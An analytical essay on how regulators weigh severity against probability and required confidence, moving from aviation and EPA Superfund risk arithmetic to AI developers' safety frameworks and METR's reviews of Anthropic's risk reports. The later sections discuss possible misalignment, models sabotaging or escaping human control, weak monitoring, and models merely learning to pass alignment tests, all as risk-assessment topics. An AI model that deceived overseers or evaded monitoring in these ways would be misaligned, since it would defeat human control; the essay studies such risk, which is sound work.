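The philosopher Huw Price infers a heavier burden of proof directly from a lower tolerated probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) relies on the principle that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Price was criticising a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about AI doomsday. Price suggested the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about 1 in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten humanity. Price also argued that people who want to set the danger aside must meet a much higher standard than those who want to take it seriously, and called this "a straightforward consequence" of the principle.

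The higher standard of evidence follows from the strict risk limit, so it isn't a second adjustment. Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that AI could never cause such a disaster, but would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if that turned out to be wrong. The overall probability is then 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times Price's limit of 1 in 10 million. The sceptic loses the argument despite being 99% sure, without anyone setting a separate standard of evidence. The other side only has to show that the probability is above the limit. Price asks whether sceptics have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong, and that chance is already part of the overall probability.

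If the sceptic got the overall probability, including the chance of being wrong, down to 1 in 20 million and was then told that this wasn't enough because everyone could die, severity would be counted twice. The limit was already set so low for that reason.

Price supports the argument with a comparison from Douglas. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting the innocent. But a jury decides whether the defendant committed the crime, and the definition of the crime doesn't depend on how bad a wrongful conviction would be. Courts therefore count the harm of a wrongful conviction only once, when they place a heavy burden of proof on the prosecution. Price's argument has already used the severity of harm to set a stricter risk limit, so the comparison doesn't support raising the burden of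 proof as well.

Price considers the objection that a low enough bar would prohibit almost anything, provided somebody claimed that the disaster would be big enough, and replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern and that the probabilities claimed for AI disasters are far from tiny. The principle also need not prohibit much because Price's bar is for taking a danger seriously, which usually costs far less than banning something. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people. An inquiry that would prevent it at a cost equivalent to ten lives is worthwhile if the probability of disaster is above 1 in 100,000. A ban that would prevent it but sacrificed benefits worth 10,000 lives is worthwhile only if the probability is above 1 in 100. At 1 in 1,000, the regulator should hold the inquiry but not impose the ban.

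## How much stricter does a test become when both standards rise?

A regulator may have good reason both to lower the risk limit for deadlier accidents and to ask for more confidence about them. It still helps to know how much stricter the combined rule is, because the second adjustment can be much larger than it looks.

### Three tests on two accidents

Suppose one plant could have an accident that kills 50 people, and another could have one that kills 5,000. HSE's line allows the smaller accident a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year and the larger one 1 in 500,000. Analysts are equally unsure about both frequencies and describe their uncertainty with a lognormal distribution whose spread, σ, is 2. There is then a 95% chance that the true frequency is within a factor of about 50 of the median estimate. That is much wider than the factor of ten HSE accepted for industrial accidents, but it isn't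 unusual in environmental health. According to *How Certain Is That Environmental Risk Estimate*, an article in the magazine *Resources*, true environmental risks could differ from the estimates by factors of tens to hundreds or more.

For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × e^(σ²/2)

percentile = median × e^(zσ)

Here z is the number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve to the chosen percentile. It is 1.645 for the 95th percentile and 3.09 for the 99.9th. With a spread of 2, the mean is about 7 times the median, the 95th percentile is about 27 times the median, and the 99.9th is about 480 times the median. A plant passes a test if its median is below the limit by at least that test's factor.

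| Test | Highest median allowed, 50 deaths | Highest median allowed, 5,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 in 37,000 | 1 in 3.7 million |
| 95th percentile | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 13.4 million |
| 99.9th percentile | 1 in 2.4 million | 1 in 242 million |

The mean test already requires some confidence. When either plant's mean is exactly at the limit, there is an 84% chance that its true frequency is below the limit. Using the 95th percentile instead of the mean makes the test about 3.6 times stricter for both plants. That may be too cautious, but it doesn't count severity twice, because the extra strictness doesn't depend on the number of deaths.

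### Raising the percentile with the death toll

Suppose the regulator requires 95% confidence for the smaller accident and 99.9% for the larger one. The highest permitted median falls from 1 in 134,000 to 1 in 242 million, a factor of about 1,800. The stricter limit accounts for a factor of 100, and the higher confidence for a further factor of 18. Since the deaths rise only a hundredfold, the regulator is in effect using a line with a slope of about -1.6, more than halfway from HSE's slope of -1 to the Dutch slope of -2.

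A plant that only just passes would kill an average of 0.0028 people a year if its accident kills 50, and 0.00015 if its accident kills 5,000. HSE's line would allow 0.01 in both cases. The regulator would refuse a plant whose accident kills 5,000 even if the accident's mean frequency were one-sixtieth of the limit.

The slope of -1.6 also depends on how uncertain the analysts are. For this schedule,

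slope = -1 - σ × (3.09 - 1.645) / ln(100)

With a spread of 1.2, which roughly matches HSE's factor of ten, the slope is about -1.4. With a spread of 3.2, it is -2. The regulator hasn't decided how much worse one large accident is than many small ones, so the weighting varies from plant to plant with the quality of the data. Someone who accepts Hill's theory may welcome this, because the theory holds that high stakes call for extra caution only when confidence is low. Others should find it odd that a regulator gives the same 5,000 deaths less weight once someone has collected better data on valves.

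A regulator who thinks that deadlier accidents are harder to predict doesn't need the schedule, because the mean test already becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. If the smaller accident has a spread of 2, its mean is 7.4 times its median. If the larger one has a spread of 3, its mean is 90 times its median. The weaker evidence about the larger accident therefore makes the mean test 12 times stricter, on top of the hundredfold difference in the limits.

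### How far can a percentile test exceed a mean test?

Dividing the formula for a percentile by the formula for the mean gives

percentile / mean = e^(zσ - σ²/2)

The exponent can also be written as z²/2 - (σ - z)²/2. The subtracted term is never negative, so the ratio is highest when σ equals z and that term is zero. The ratio is then e^(z²/2), or about 3.9 at the 95th percentile, 15 at the 99th and 118 at the 99.9th. If the uncertainty is lognormal, a regulator who demands 95% confidence can therefore be at most about four times as strict as one who uses the mean.

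The cap is higher for other distributions. The risk has at least a 5% chance of being at or above its 95th percentile, so its mean must be at least a twentieth of that percentile. For any distribution, the ratio of the percentile to the mean is therefore at most 20 at the 95th percentile and 1,000 at the 99.9th.

The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates risks, contains a table that makes the comparison for different spreads. Some of its figures, with the median set to 1, are:

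| Spread | Mean | 95th percentile | 95th percentile divided by mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 2.28 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 5.18 | 3.1 |
| 1.645 | 3.87 | 14.97 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 26.84 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 90 | 139 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 721 | 0.24 |

### When the percentile test is the laxer one

In the last row of the table, the mean is four times the 95th percentile. The mean exceeds the 95th percentile whenever σ is more than 2z, which is about 3.3. At least 95% of the mean then comes from the worst 5% of possibilities, and how bad those are doesn't affect the result of a percentile test.

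If the plant that could kill 50 people has a spread of 4 and its 95th percentile is exactly at the limit of 1 in 5,000, its mean is about four times the limit. Part of that excess is unrealistic, because the lognormal distribution gives some weight to frequencies above one accident a year. But even with the frequency capped at one a year, the mean is still about twice the limit.

The earlier example of the AI model and the hospital has the same problem. Suppose the regulator is 96% sure that the probability of an attack is 1 in 2,000, and 4% sure that it is 1 in 50. The 95th percentile is 1 in 2,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the overall probability is about 1 in 780, which exceeds the limit.

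Spreads above 3.3 do occur. In an appendix to the 1994 report, *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Adam Finkel cites a finding about animal experiments that measure how strongly a chemical causes cancer. Even if everyone agrees on the model, random variation in a typical experiment can leave a 90% confidence range that spans five orders of magnitude. If that uncertainty is lognormal, its spread is about 3.5. A regulator that adopts a 95th-percentile test to be careful about poorly understood dangers may therefore be less careful than one that uses the mean. A 99.9th-percentile test would stay stricter than the mean test up to a spread of about 6.2, but at narrower spreads it could be as much as 118 times stricter.

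An EPA (2004) staff paper gives an example of 100 soil samples. Of these, 97 contain 1 part per million of a pollutant, and the other three contain 50, 100 and 1,700. The 95th percentile is 1 part per million, the same as the cleanest sample, but the mean is about 19 (the paper prints 1.947, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point).

The National Research Council's committee suggested that EPA could instead use the mean of the worst 5% of possibilities. That figure is always at least as high as both the overall mean and the 95th percentile, and it can't exceed 20 times the overall mean. With a spread of 2, it is 95 times the median, and a test based on it would be about 13 times as strict as a test based on the overall mean.

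The committee also had doubts about using the mean when scientists disagree about which theory is right. Suppose there is an even chance that a chemical causes no cancers in humans or that it causes 2,000 deaths a year. The mean is 1,000 deaths, which is wrong under either theory. The committee compared this to a hurricane that will hit either New Orleans or Tampa. It would be foolish to send all the relief workers to Alabama because it lies in between. That is a good reason to report the two theories separately. But the analogy is imperfect, because relief workers in Alabama are useless wherever the storm lands, while mean deaths rise in proportion to the probability of harm. A regulator who wants the fewest deaths can still compare the mean with the limit if the only options are to approve or refuse and someone can justify the even odds.

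### Multiplying cautious inputs

A regulator who asks for a 95th-percentile estimate of risk may get a more cautious one. In the 1980s and 1990s, critics of US environmental regulation complained that agencies chose a cautious value for each input to a calculation and then multiplied these values. To estimate how many cancers a factory causes, for example, an assessor might multiply the amount of a chemical that escapes, the share that reaches people, and the chance that each unit causes cancer.

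Suppose these three inputs are independent, lognormal and equally uncertain, and the final estimate has a spread of 2. The squares of the spreads add up, so each input has a spread of 2/√3, or about 1.15, and its 95th percentile is 6.7 times its median. An assessor who uses the 95th percentile for all three gets a result about 300 times the median risk. That is 11 times the true 95th percentile and 40 times the mean.

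This result falls at 2.85 standard deviations (1.645 × √3), or about the 99.8th percentile, so the chance that the true risk is higher is about 1 in 460 instead of 1 in 20. With two inputs the result would be at the 99th percentile, and with five at about the 99.99th.

In 1986 two Harvard economists, Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence*, gave a simpler version of the calculation. If an assessor multiplies five independent factors and uses twice the expected value for each, the result is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. They described several ways in which EPA's estimates leaned upwards:

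- EPA often assumed that factories run at full capacity, though few do.
- Its estimates of the highest individual risk assumed that somebody spends a whole lifetime at the most polluted spot, without ever going to work or even indoors.
- It counted benign tumours in animals as well as malignant ones.
- It converted doses from animals to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised estimates from mouse studies by a factor of about 13.

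For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, experts considered just two possible values for each of three factors, and the highest estimate was 35,000 times the lowest. Nichols and Zeckhauser accepted that nobody could tell which set of assumptions was best. They objected that standard procedures would pick the most cautious assumption at each step, and that the officials making the decisions usually saw only the result.

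### Superfund

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up land contaminated with hazardous waste. Burmaster and Harris (1993), in *The Magnitude of Compounding Conservatisms in Superfund Risk Assessments*, argued that the methods and exposure figures in EPA's guidance compounded cautious assumptions, so that clean-ups had to protect people far more than EPA's own goals required. EPA had decided that the cancer risk left after a clean-up should be between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000 (the paper's abstract has 1 in 10, evidently a misprint), and that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a risk above that goal.

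The three-input example gives an idea of how large the effect could be. If the inputs describe differences between people and the assessor sets all three at the 95th percentile, only about 0.2% of people would face a risk above the goal, although EPA had decided to accept 5–10%.

EPA replied in its 2004 paper that compounding works like this only if all the inputs vary to the same degree and have distributions of the same shape, which is "rarely the case". At a typical Superfund site, the concentration of a chemical varies enormously from place to place, while other inputs, such as how much air people breathe, vary much less. Assessors use an average for the concentration and high values for one or more of the others. (Strictly, they use an upper confidence limit on the average, which is close to the average itself when there are many samples.)

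The arithmetic supports EPA here. Suppose the concentration has a spread of 2, and two other inputs each have 95% of their values within about 25% of their median. An assessor who uses the mean concentration and the 95th percentile for the other two inputs gets an estimate at about the 88th percentile. That estimate is only 1.4 times the mean, compared with 40 times when all three inputs were equally uncertain and set at the 95th percentile.

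How cautious a result is depends little on the number of cautious inputs and more on whether the assessor was cautious about the inputs that vary most. EPA conceded that without a detailed analysis of the uncertainty, nobody can determine where its estimates fall in the range of plausible risks. This weakens the same paper's claim that combining EPA's assumptions "does not result in exaggerated estimates".

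### Can caution make people less safe?

If every estimate were too high by the same factor, a regulator could still rank dangers correctly. Nichols and Zeckhauser objected that the factor varies, so agencies spend too much on some small risks and tolerate larger ones. In the late 1970s, for example, EPA gave high priority to benzene emissions from plants that make a chemical called maleic anhydride, using estimates about five times higher than its final ones.

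This could lead to more deaths. Suppose an agency can afford to clean up only one of two sites. The first would cause one death on average, but the assessor doubles each of five factors and reports 32. The second would cause ten deaths on average, and the assessor has good measurements and reports ten. The agency cleans up the first site and saves one life instead of ten.

It is harder to say whether this happens often. Nichols and Zeckhauser called it an open question whether cautious estimates raise or lower risk overall. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, a National Academies paper, concludes that caution protects people under some reasonable assumptions and fails to under others. *Risk Assessment at OSHA*, a letter to the magazine that had published Nichols and Zeckhauser's article, replied that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, relied on best estimates, not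 upper bounds. If so, the article was wrong about OSHA, but its point about priorities becomes stronger, because anyone comparing OSHA's figures with EPA's would have been comparing best estimates with upper bounds.

Finkel accepted that the most serious objection to cautious estimates is that they can rank risks in the wrong order. In *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, he pointed out that assuming someone lives at a factory's boundary is nearly right for some factories and far too pessimistic for others, so a factory with a higher estimate can be the less dangerous one. He doubted that best estimates would solve the problem, because one risk can have the higher median or mean while another has the higher upper bound, and then no single ranking is correct.

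### The case for "plausible conservatism"

In his appendix to the 1994 report, Finkel argued that caution was justified when scientists have several plausible theories about how a chemical causes cancer. He thought EPA should start with the theory that gives the highest risk and replace it only when knowledgeable scientists generally agree that it is no longer plausible. He also wanted EPA to then calculate how uncertain that theory's figures are, check the results against any available observations, and let the official in charge choose openly how cautious to be about those figures.

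One of Finkel's replies to the complaint about multiplying cautious inputs is that if inputs are so uncertain that their 95th percentiles are below their means, multiplying those percentiles gives a result even further below the mean. With three inputs that each have a spread of 4, the product of the 95th percentiles is about 70 times lower than the mean. This is correct, but only if each input has a spread above 3.3. Three such inputs would leave the final estimate uncertain by a factor of tens of thousands in either direction. At more ordinary spreads, the critics are right that the excess builds up.

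Finkel makes a stronger, more general argument that anyone who wants the mean has to investigate the high possibilities first, even if they don't intend to be cautious. In a sample of 5,000 homes in Pennsylvania, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20% of the homes had more than that. A "central" estimate that describes the typical home would therefore badly understate the average exposure.

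He also argued that the public would rather waste money than lose lives. An industry group had compared EPA's estimates to an inflated forecast of how long a taxi takes to reach Dulles Airport. Finkel replied that travellers want an inflated forecast, because arriving ten minutes late for a flight is much worse than arriving ten minutes early. If each minute of lateness is 19 times as bad as a minute of waiting, the traveller should allow for the 95th percentile of the journey time. Leaving a minute earlier than that has a 95% chance of adding a minute of waiting and a 5% chance of preventing a minute of lateness, so the expected harm and benefit are equal.

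The comparison is less helpful for approving a plant. A traveller needs an allowance for lateness because a forecast of the average journey time treats early and late minutes alike. But if an accident is ten times more frequent than expected, it kills ten times as many people on average, and an estimate based on the mean frequency already includes those deaths in full. A regulator can justify using an estimate above the mean only by considering an error that kills people worse than one that wastes resources of the same value. Finkel made clear that he meant this kind of preference, and he found support for it in laws such as the Clean Air Act, which requires "an ample margin of safety". The preference is reasonable, but a regulator who has already built it into the limit shouldn't apply it again to the estimate.

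The committee couldn't agree on Finkel's proposal, so the report also contains an opposing appendix, *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. The appendix accepts cautious assumptions where data are missing, but objects to making caution a test that new science has to pass, because this would discourage research. It gives the example of formaldehyde, for which EPA's standard assumptions gave an upper estimate of 1.6% for the cancer risk at 1 part per million. The estimate fell to 0.28% when scientists used measurements of how the chemical binds to DNA in rats, and then to 0.033%, nearly 50 times lower than the original, when they used measurements from monkeys.

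The opposing appendix also holds that officials should decide how cautious to be, and that assessors should give them the range of possible risks instead of one number. It argues that a traveller would rather hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, than get one padded figure. The appendix seems right about who should choose, and Finkel largely agreed when the uncertainty was about figures within a theory. But he replied that officials can't add a sensible margin of safety until assessors have worked out how bad the risk could plausibly be.

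### Were the estimates really too high?

The dispute was partly about facts, and the National Research Council considered two case studies with opposite conclusions. In one, EPA's estimate of the risk from a coal-fired power plant was only at the 83rd percentile. The 95th percentile was 2.5 times higher, and there was about a 1% chance that EPA's figure was too low by more than a factor of ten. In the other, EPA had put the highest individual risk from a source of butadiene, an industrial chemical, at about 10%, but the study's "reasonable worst case" was 0.15%.

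Neither study settles much. The committee noted that the butadiene study had compared incompatible models, and that both studies had mixed uncertainty about the risk with differences between people. The power plant estimate, at the 83rd percentile, also isn't necessarily too low. With a spread of 2, the mean is at the 84th percentile, so the estimate could have been close to the mean.

Finkel also cited methylene chloride, a solvent. EPA had lowered its estimate of how strongly the solvent causes cancer by a factor of 9, but an analysis by government researchers found that a true 95th-percentile estimate would have been 1.5 times higher than EPA's original estimate. For about two dozen substances, scientists could also compare predictions from animals with cancers among people. One group found that cautious methods agreed fairly well with the human data on average, though Finkel acknowledged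 that so few substances were a limited basis for generalising.

Part of the explanation is that agencies weren't consistently cautious. Latin, in *Good Science, Bad Regulation, and Toxic Risk Assessment* (1988), observed that assessors used cautious assumptions on some important questions and best guesses or whatever was most convenient on others, without explaining why. *Aggregation*, another chapter of the 1994 report, warns against calling such a mixture an upper bound, especially when the best guesses are used for the most uncertain inputs. The critics were right that multiplying cautious inputs can produce absurd estimates, but they didn't show that EPA's estimates were generally absurd.

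### What carries over to severity

A confidence requirement that rises with severity works much like a compounded estimate: different people make separate protective choices, and the effects multiply. In the example with 5,000 deaths, raising the requirement from 95% to 99.9% made the test 18 times stricter, even though the increase looks small. This can also distort priorities. Under that schedule, a regulator could make one plant spend heavily to bring its average below 0.00015 deaths a year, while accepting 0.0028 from another plant where the same money might have saved more people.

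However, Superfund's caution didn't increase with the number of deaths, so the critics were objecting to the repeated counting of doubt, not of severity. Some of the percentiles in that dispute also concerned whom to protect rather than doubt. EPA's goal that no more than 5–10% of people should face a higher risk is an example, since some people drink more of the contaminated water than others. A regulator could sensibly ask to be 95% sure that 95% of people are within the limit, because the first figure concerns doubt and the second concerns how many people to protect. But for a single plant and a single type of accident, the limit and the required confidence concern the same frequency, so it's much easier for one to repeat the other.

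A published schedule is also visible, so anyone who knows the spread can calculate its effect. Superfund's extra caution, by contrast, was scattered across guidance documents and depended on how many inputs a calculation had. But a schedule loses this advantage if analysts have already been cautious. If an analyst multiplies three 95th percentiles, as in the earlier example, and reports the result as a median, and the regulator then applies the 99.9% test for an accident that kills 5,000 people, the true median would have to be about 144,000 times below the limit, or once in 72 billion years. The mean test would require once in 3.7 million years.

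## Do current AI safety frameworks and rules count severity twice?

Requiring more confidence for more severe harms can count severity twice only if a risk limit already accounts for severity. AI developers mostly base their decisions on what a model can do, so the effect of severity is harder to see in those decisions than on an F-N graph.

### From risk limits to capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues want developers to set risk limits, but to use them mainly for choosing capability thresholds. A developer would first decide how much risk of a given harm is acceptable. It would then build a risk model, which traces the steps from an AI's abilities to the harm, and use it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. An AI that reaches this level would need safeguards that bring the risk back below the limit.

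In the example of the model that could help someone attack a hospital, the limit is 1 in 1,000 a year. Suppose 20 groups would try each year, and each would have a 1 in 40,000 chance of killing ten people with help from a fairly capable model, or 1 in 10,000 with help from a better one. The yearly probability would be about 1 in 2,000 with the first model and 1 in 500 with the second, so the capability threshold lies between them. Safeguards that stop three-quarters of the attempts would lower the probability for the better model to 1 in 2,000, which is below the limit.

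This approach is indirect because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable. They rely on risk models and expert judgement because there have been few incidents to learn from. Developers know what their models can do, but governments know more about who might attack and what is vulnerable. Tests of a model's abilities give much less uncertain results. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk limits should inform decisions but not determine them until the estimates improve.

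Under their advice, severity can affect the limit more than once. Besides setting a limit for each severity, they favour a larger safety margin for more consequential and irreversible harms, and they note that some regulators also use steeper lines. Suppose a developer starts with limits of 1 in 10,000 for 100 deaths and 1 in 100,000 for 1,000 deaths, then divides the first by 2 and the second by 10 as a margin. The limits become 1 in 20,000 and 1 in a million, so the limit for 1,000 deaths is 50 times stricter than the limit for 100. If the developer had started with a slope of -2, it would be 500 times stricter.

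Irreversibility is a separate reason for some of this caution, since nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. But the safety margin exists to cover errors in the estimates, so a developer who has made it larger for worse harms has already allowed for both uncertainty and severity. Demanding more confidence for the same reasons would count them twice.

### What the developers' frameworks require

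None of the three leading American developers has built its framework around a numerical limit on the probability of harm. Under Anthropic's March 2025 policy, a model that passed certain thresholds, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, needed a stricter set of precautions called ASL-3. The company planned a still stricter set, ASL-4, and published sketches of it that used safety cases. The evidence therefore had to become stronger as models became more dangerous. Anthropic also had to argue that a new model was "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold. This margin allowed for doubt about what the model could do, and didn't explicitly depend on how many people might die.

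Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026 with a third version, which relies on regular risk reports. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about the risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A standard of evidence gives severity little weight if nothing has to happen when a developer fails to meet it.

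Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. One is that severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer didn't intend.) Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, each based on a different kind of evidence, such as experience with earlier models. In two of them, such misalignment is described as "unlikely", and in the other two as "somewhat unlikely". Suppose "unlikely" means the argument has a 10% chance of being wrong, and "somewhat unlikely" means 30%. If the four arguments are independent, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 1 in 1,100. If one blind spot could undermine all four, it might be as high as 1 in 10. Readers could therefore accept everything in the report and still differ by a factor of about 100 in their estimates of the risk.

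Anthropic counts severity when it claims in the report that "expected harm" is low, since expected harm combines how bad an outcome would be with how likely it is. There is less sign that it also requires more confidence for worse harms. It argues separately about reversible and irreversible threats from its own use of the models, but it concludes that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" both for the irreversible threats and for nearly all the reversible ones. If it required more confidence for irreversible harm, we would expect a stronger word than "likely".

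OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers only "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to such harm easier, and one at the "Critical" level could open new routes. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing a High model, and must also have them while developing a Critical one. The framework gives no figure for the tolerated risk or the required confidence. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI did allow for uncertainty by testing versions of a model that it had adapted to be the "worst known case" for a given danger.

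Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by the main routes the company can foresee. Under its February 2025 framework, a model that reached one of these levels could go on general release only after a company body judged its safety case adequate. The framework had no numerical limit on the probability of harm. Google DeepMind also planned tests to give early warning before a model reached a level. The margin between the warning and the level depends on how fast models improve between tests, so it too is an allowance for uncertainty.

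The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored five developers' frameworks in July 2025. These are some of its scores for how fully each framework met a criterion:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated risk defined at least in words | 25% | 50% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Tolerated risk defined by scenarios with probabilities | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 75% |
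| Tolerated risk defined as severity times probability | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Numerical thresholds for warning signs | 50% | 25% | 10% | 0% | 75% |

Only xAI scored above 10% for attaching probabilities to the harms it would tolerate. Anthropic scored much higher on warning signs than on tolerated risk. This is possible because a warning sign can be a numerical threshold on a test, such as "the model completes 50% of these tasks", which doesn't measure how likely anyone is to die.

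### The margin in the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act requires measures against the largest risks from general-purpose models to be proportionate and to take account of both severity and probability. The Code of Practice, whose final version appeared in July 2025, gives developers one way to comply. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, noted that a draft of the Code asked developers to sort models into tiers of risk. In the final version, developers who sign the Code define these tiers themselves, mainly by capability. They must estimate the probability and severity of harm but may do so in words, and the Code sets no numerical limit.

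The Code requires a safety margin that allows for limits and uncertainty in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, a model may improve after its assessment, testers may not have brought out everything it can do, or someone might get around the safeguards. The margin must also be "appropriate" for the risk, which the Act defines as a combination of probability and severity. A developer could therefore use a larger margin for worse harms, although the Code doesn't clearly require this. Under the Code, scrutiny should also be proportionate to the risk, so the evidence may have to be more detailed for worse harms too.

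A developer might measure how often its model helps a novice complete a dangerous task, and set the tier boundary at 40% for cyberattacks and 20% for biological weapons because a biological attack could kill more people. If its tests tend to understate both abilities by about 5 percentage points, a 5-point margin for each danger accounts for that. If the developer instead uses a 15-point margin for biology, lowering that boundary to 5%, it should have a further reason, such as less reliable biology tests, because it has already halved the boundary to account for the possible deaths.

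### Is the evidence standard the only place severity counts?

If a framework sets no limit on the probability of harm, severity may affect its decisions only through the standard of evidence. A regulator who demanded stronger evidence for worse harms would then be counting severity only once.

Current frameworks count severity twice only to some extent. OpenAI uses its definition of severe harm to decide which dangers to track. Developers also consider severity when they set capability thresholds and decide how strict their safeguards should be. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that developers seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could *possibly* lead to large-scale harm, not how likely this was. They warned that this can make thresholds too restrictive, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may improve its defences.

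But double counting requires that the first standard already takes full account of severity, and few capability thresholds do. Under OpenAI's definition, an attack that kills 5,000 people and one that kills 5 million are both severe harm. A regulator who wants more evidence about the deadlier attack is responding to a difference that the definition ignores. The regulator could still be counting severity twice if OpenAI has already chosen a stricter threshold or stronger safeguards for that attack.

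Whether the higher standard is excessive depends on how likely harm is if a model has crossed a threshold unnoticed. In the example of the model that could help attack a city's water supply, 99% confidence was enough if a false claim meant a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack, but far too little if it meant a 1 in 100 chance.

The frameworks don't give the figure needed to tell these cases apart, so neither critics nor defenders can show whether a higher standard of evidence counts severity twice. The best remedy is to estimate the risk each threshold corresponds to, as Koessler and colleagues propose, because a threshold chosen without regard to likelihood may be far too cautious or not cautious enough. The developer can then derive the required confidence from that risk.

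### What METR concluded about Anthropic's reports

Reviews of Anthropic's reports show that someone can judge a risk and the evidence for it differently. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own, but they were only moderately confident in some of the claims behind this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, although one disagreement slightly reduced its confidence.

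METR (2026) reached a similar verdict in March on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. It found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak, but weeks of public use without a major incident had made it more confident. Such a record is useful for the same reason as a run of tests without a failure, but it is much weaker evidence that a model won't cause a rare disaster or misbehave in situations that haven't come up yet.

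By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", though it thought the evidence could still plausibly support the lower rating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that the rating for automated research, the danger that AI speeds up its own development, stayed at "low", but that Anthropic held it with noticeably less conviction. The best tests had become too easy to show the models' full ability. If "low" referred to an overall probability, less confidence in the rating would normally raise that probability. It could still fall within the range Anthropic calls low, but nobody can check this without knowing the range's upper limit.

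METR then reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right about the low risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on the safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company commented.

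The two verdicts are consistent because they concern different claims. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is misaligned in a way that Anthropic has missed, which is too high to rule out misalignment. If the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, the chance of a catastrophe might be only 1 in 10,000 even if it is misaligned. The possible misalignment would then add 1 in 100,000 to the overall probability of a catastrophe. The model's limited capabilities work like Strigini's backup claim, because they keep the risk down even if the main claim, that the model is aligned, is false.

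This protection disappears as models improve. If a later model would have a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe when misaligned, the same 10% doubt about its alignment adds 1 in 1,000 to the risk. Anthropic would then need much better evidence of alignment, even if the possible catastrophe were no worse than before. This wouldn't count severity again, because the evidence would need to be stronger due to the higher chance of catastrophe if the model is misaligned.

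Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that the company had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a serious objection, because a reassuring report is weak evidence if Anthropic would have written much the same report about a dangerous model. Suppose you initially think there is a 10% chance that the risk is high. You also think Anthropic would report a low risk 95% of the time if the risk were low and 80% of the time if it were high. After reading a report that the risk is low, you should still think there is about an 8.6% chance that it is high. If Anthropic would report a high risk as low only 10% of the time, that chance should fall to about 1.2%.

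Raising the required confidence solves neither problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that it's hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on alignment tests. Requiring 99.9% confidence instead of 99% assumes that somebody can tell those two levels apart. For now, a regulator would probably learn more by asking which tests a dangerous model would fail.

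METR had much greater access to Anthropic's private data for a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Crossing that threshold is a good reason to look harder at the evidence, but a regulator shouldn't treat it as proof that the risk is unacceptable, since a warning threshold is useful only if models cross it before the risk becomes high.

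### The complaint that frameworks assume too much confidence

Some critics think developers count severity far too little. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examined five frameworks that companies published between 2023 and early 2025. Their essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, though they speak only for themselves. They found that no framework stated how much remaining risk the company considered acceptable or provided for estimating any probabilities. Their view of xAI is harsher than the Future of Life Institute's.

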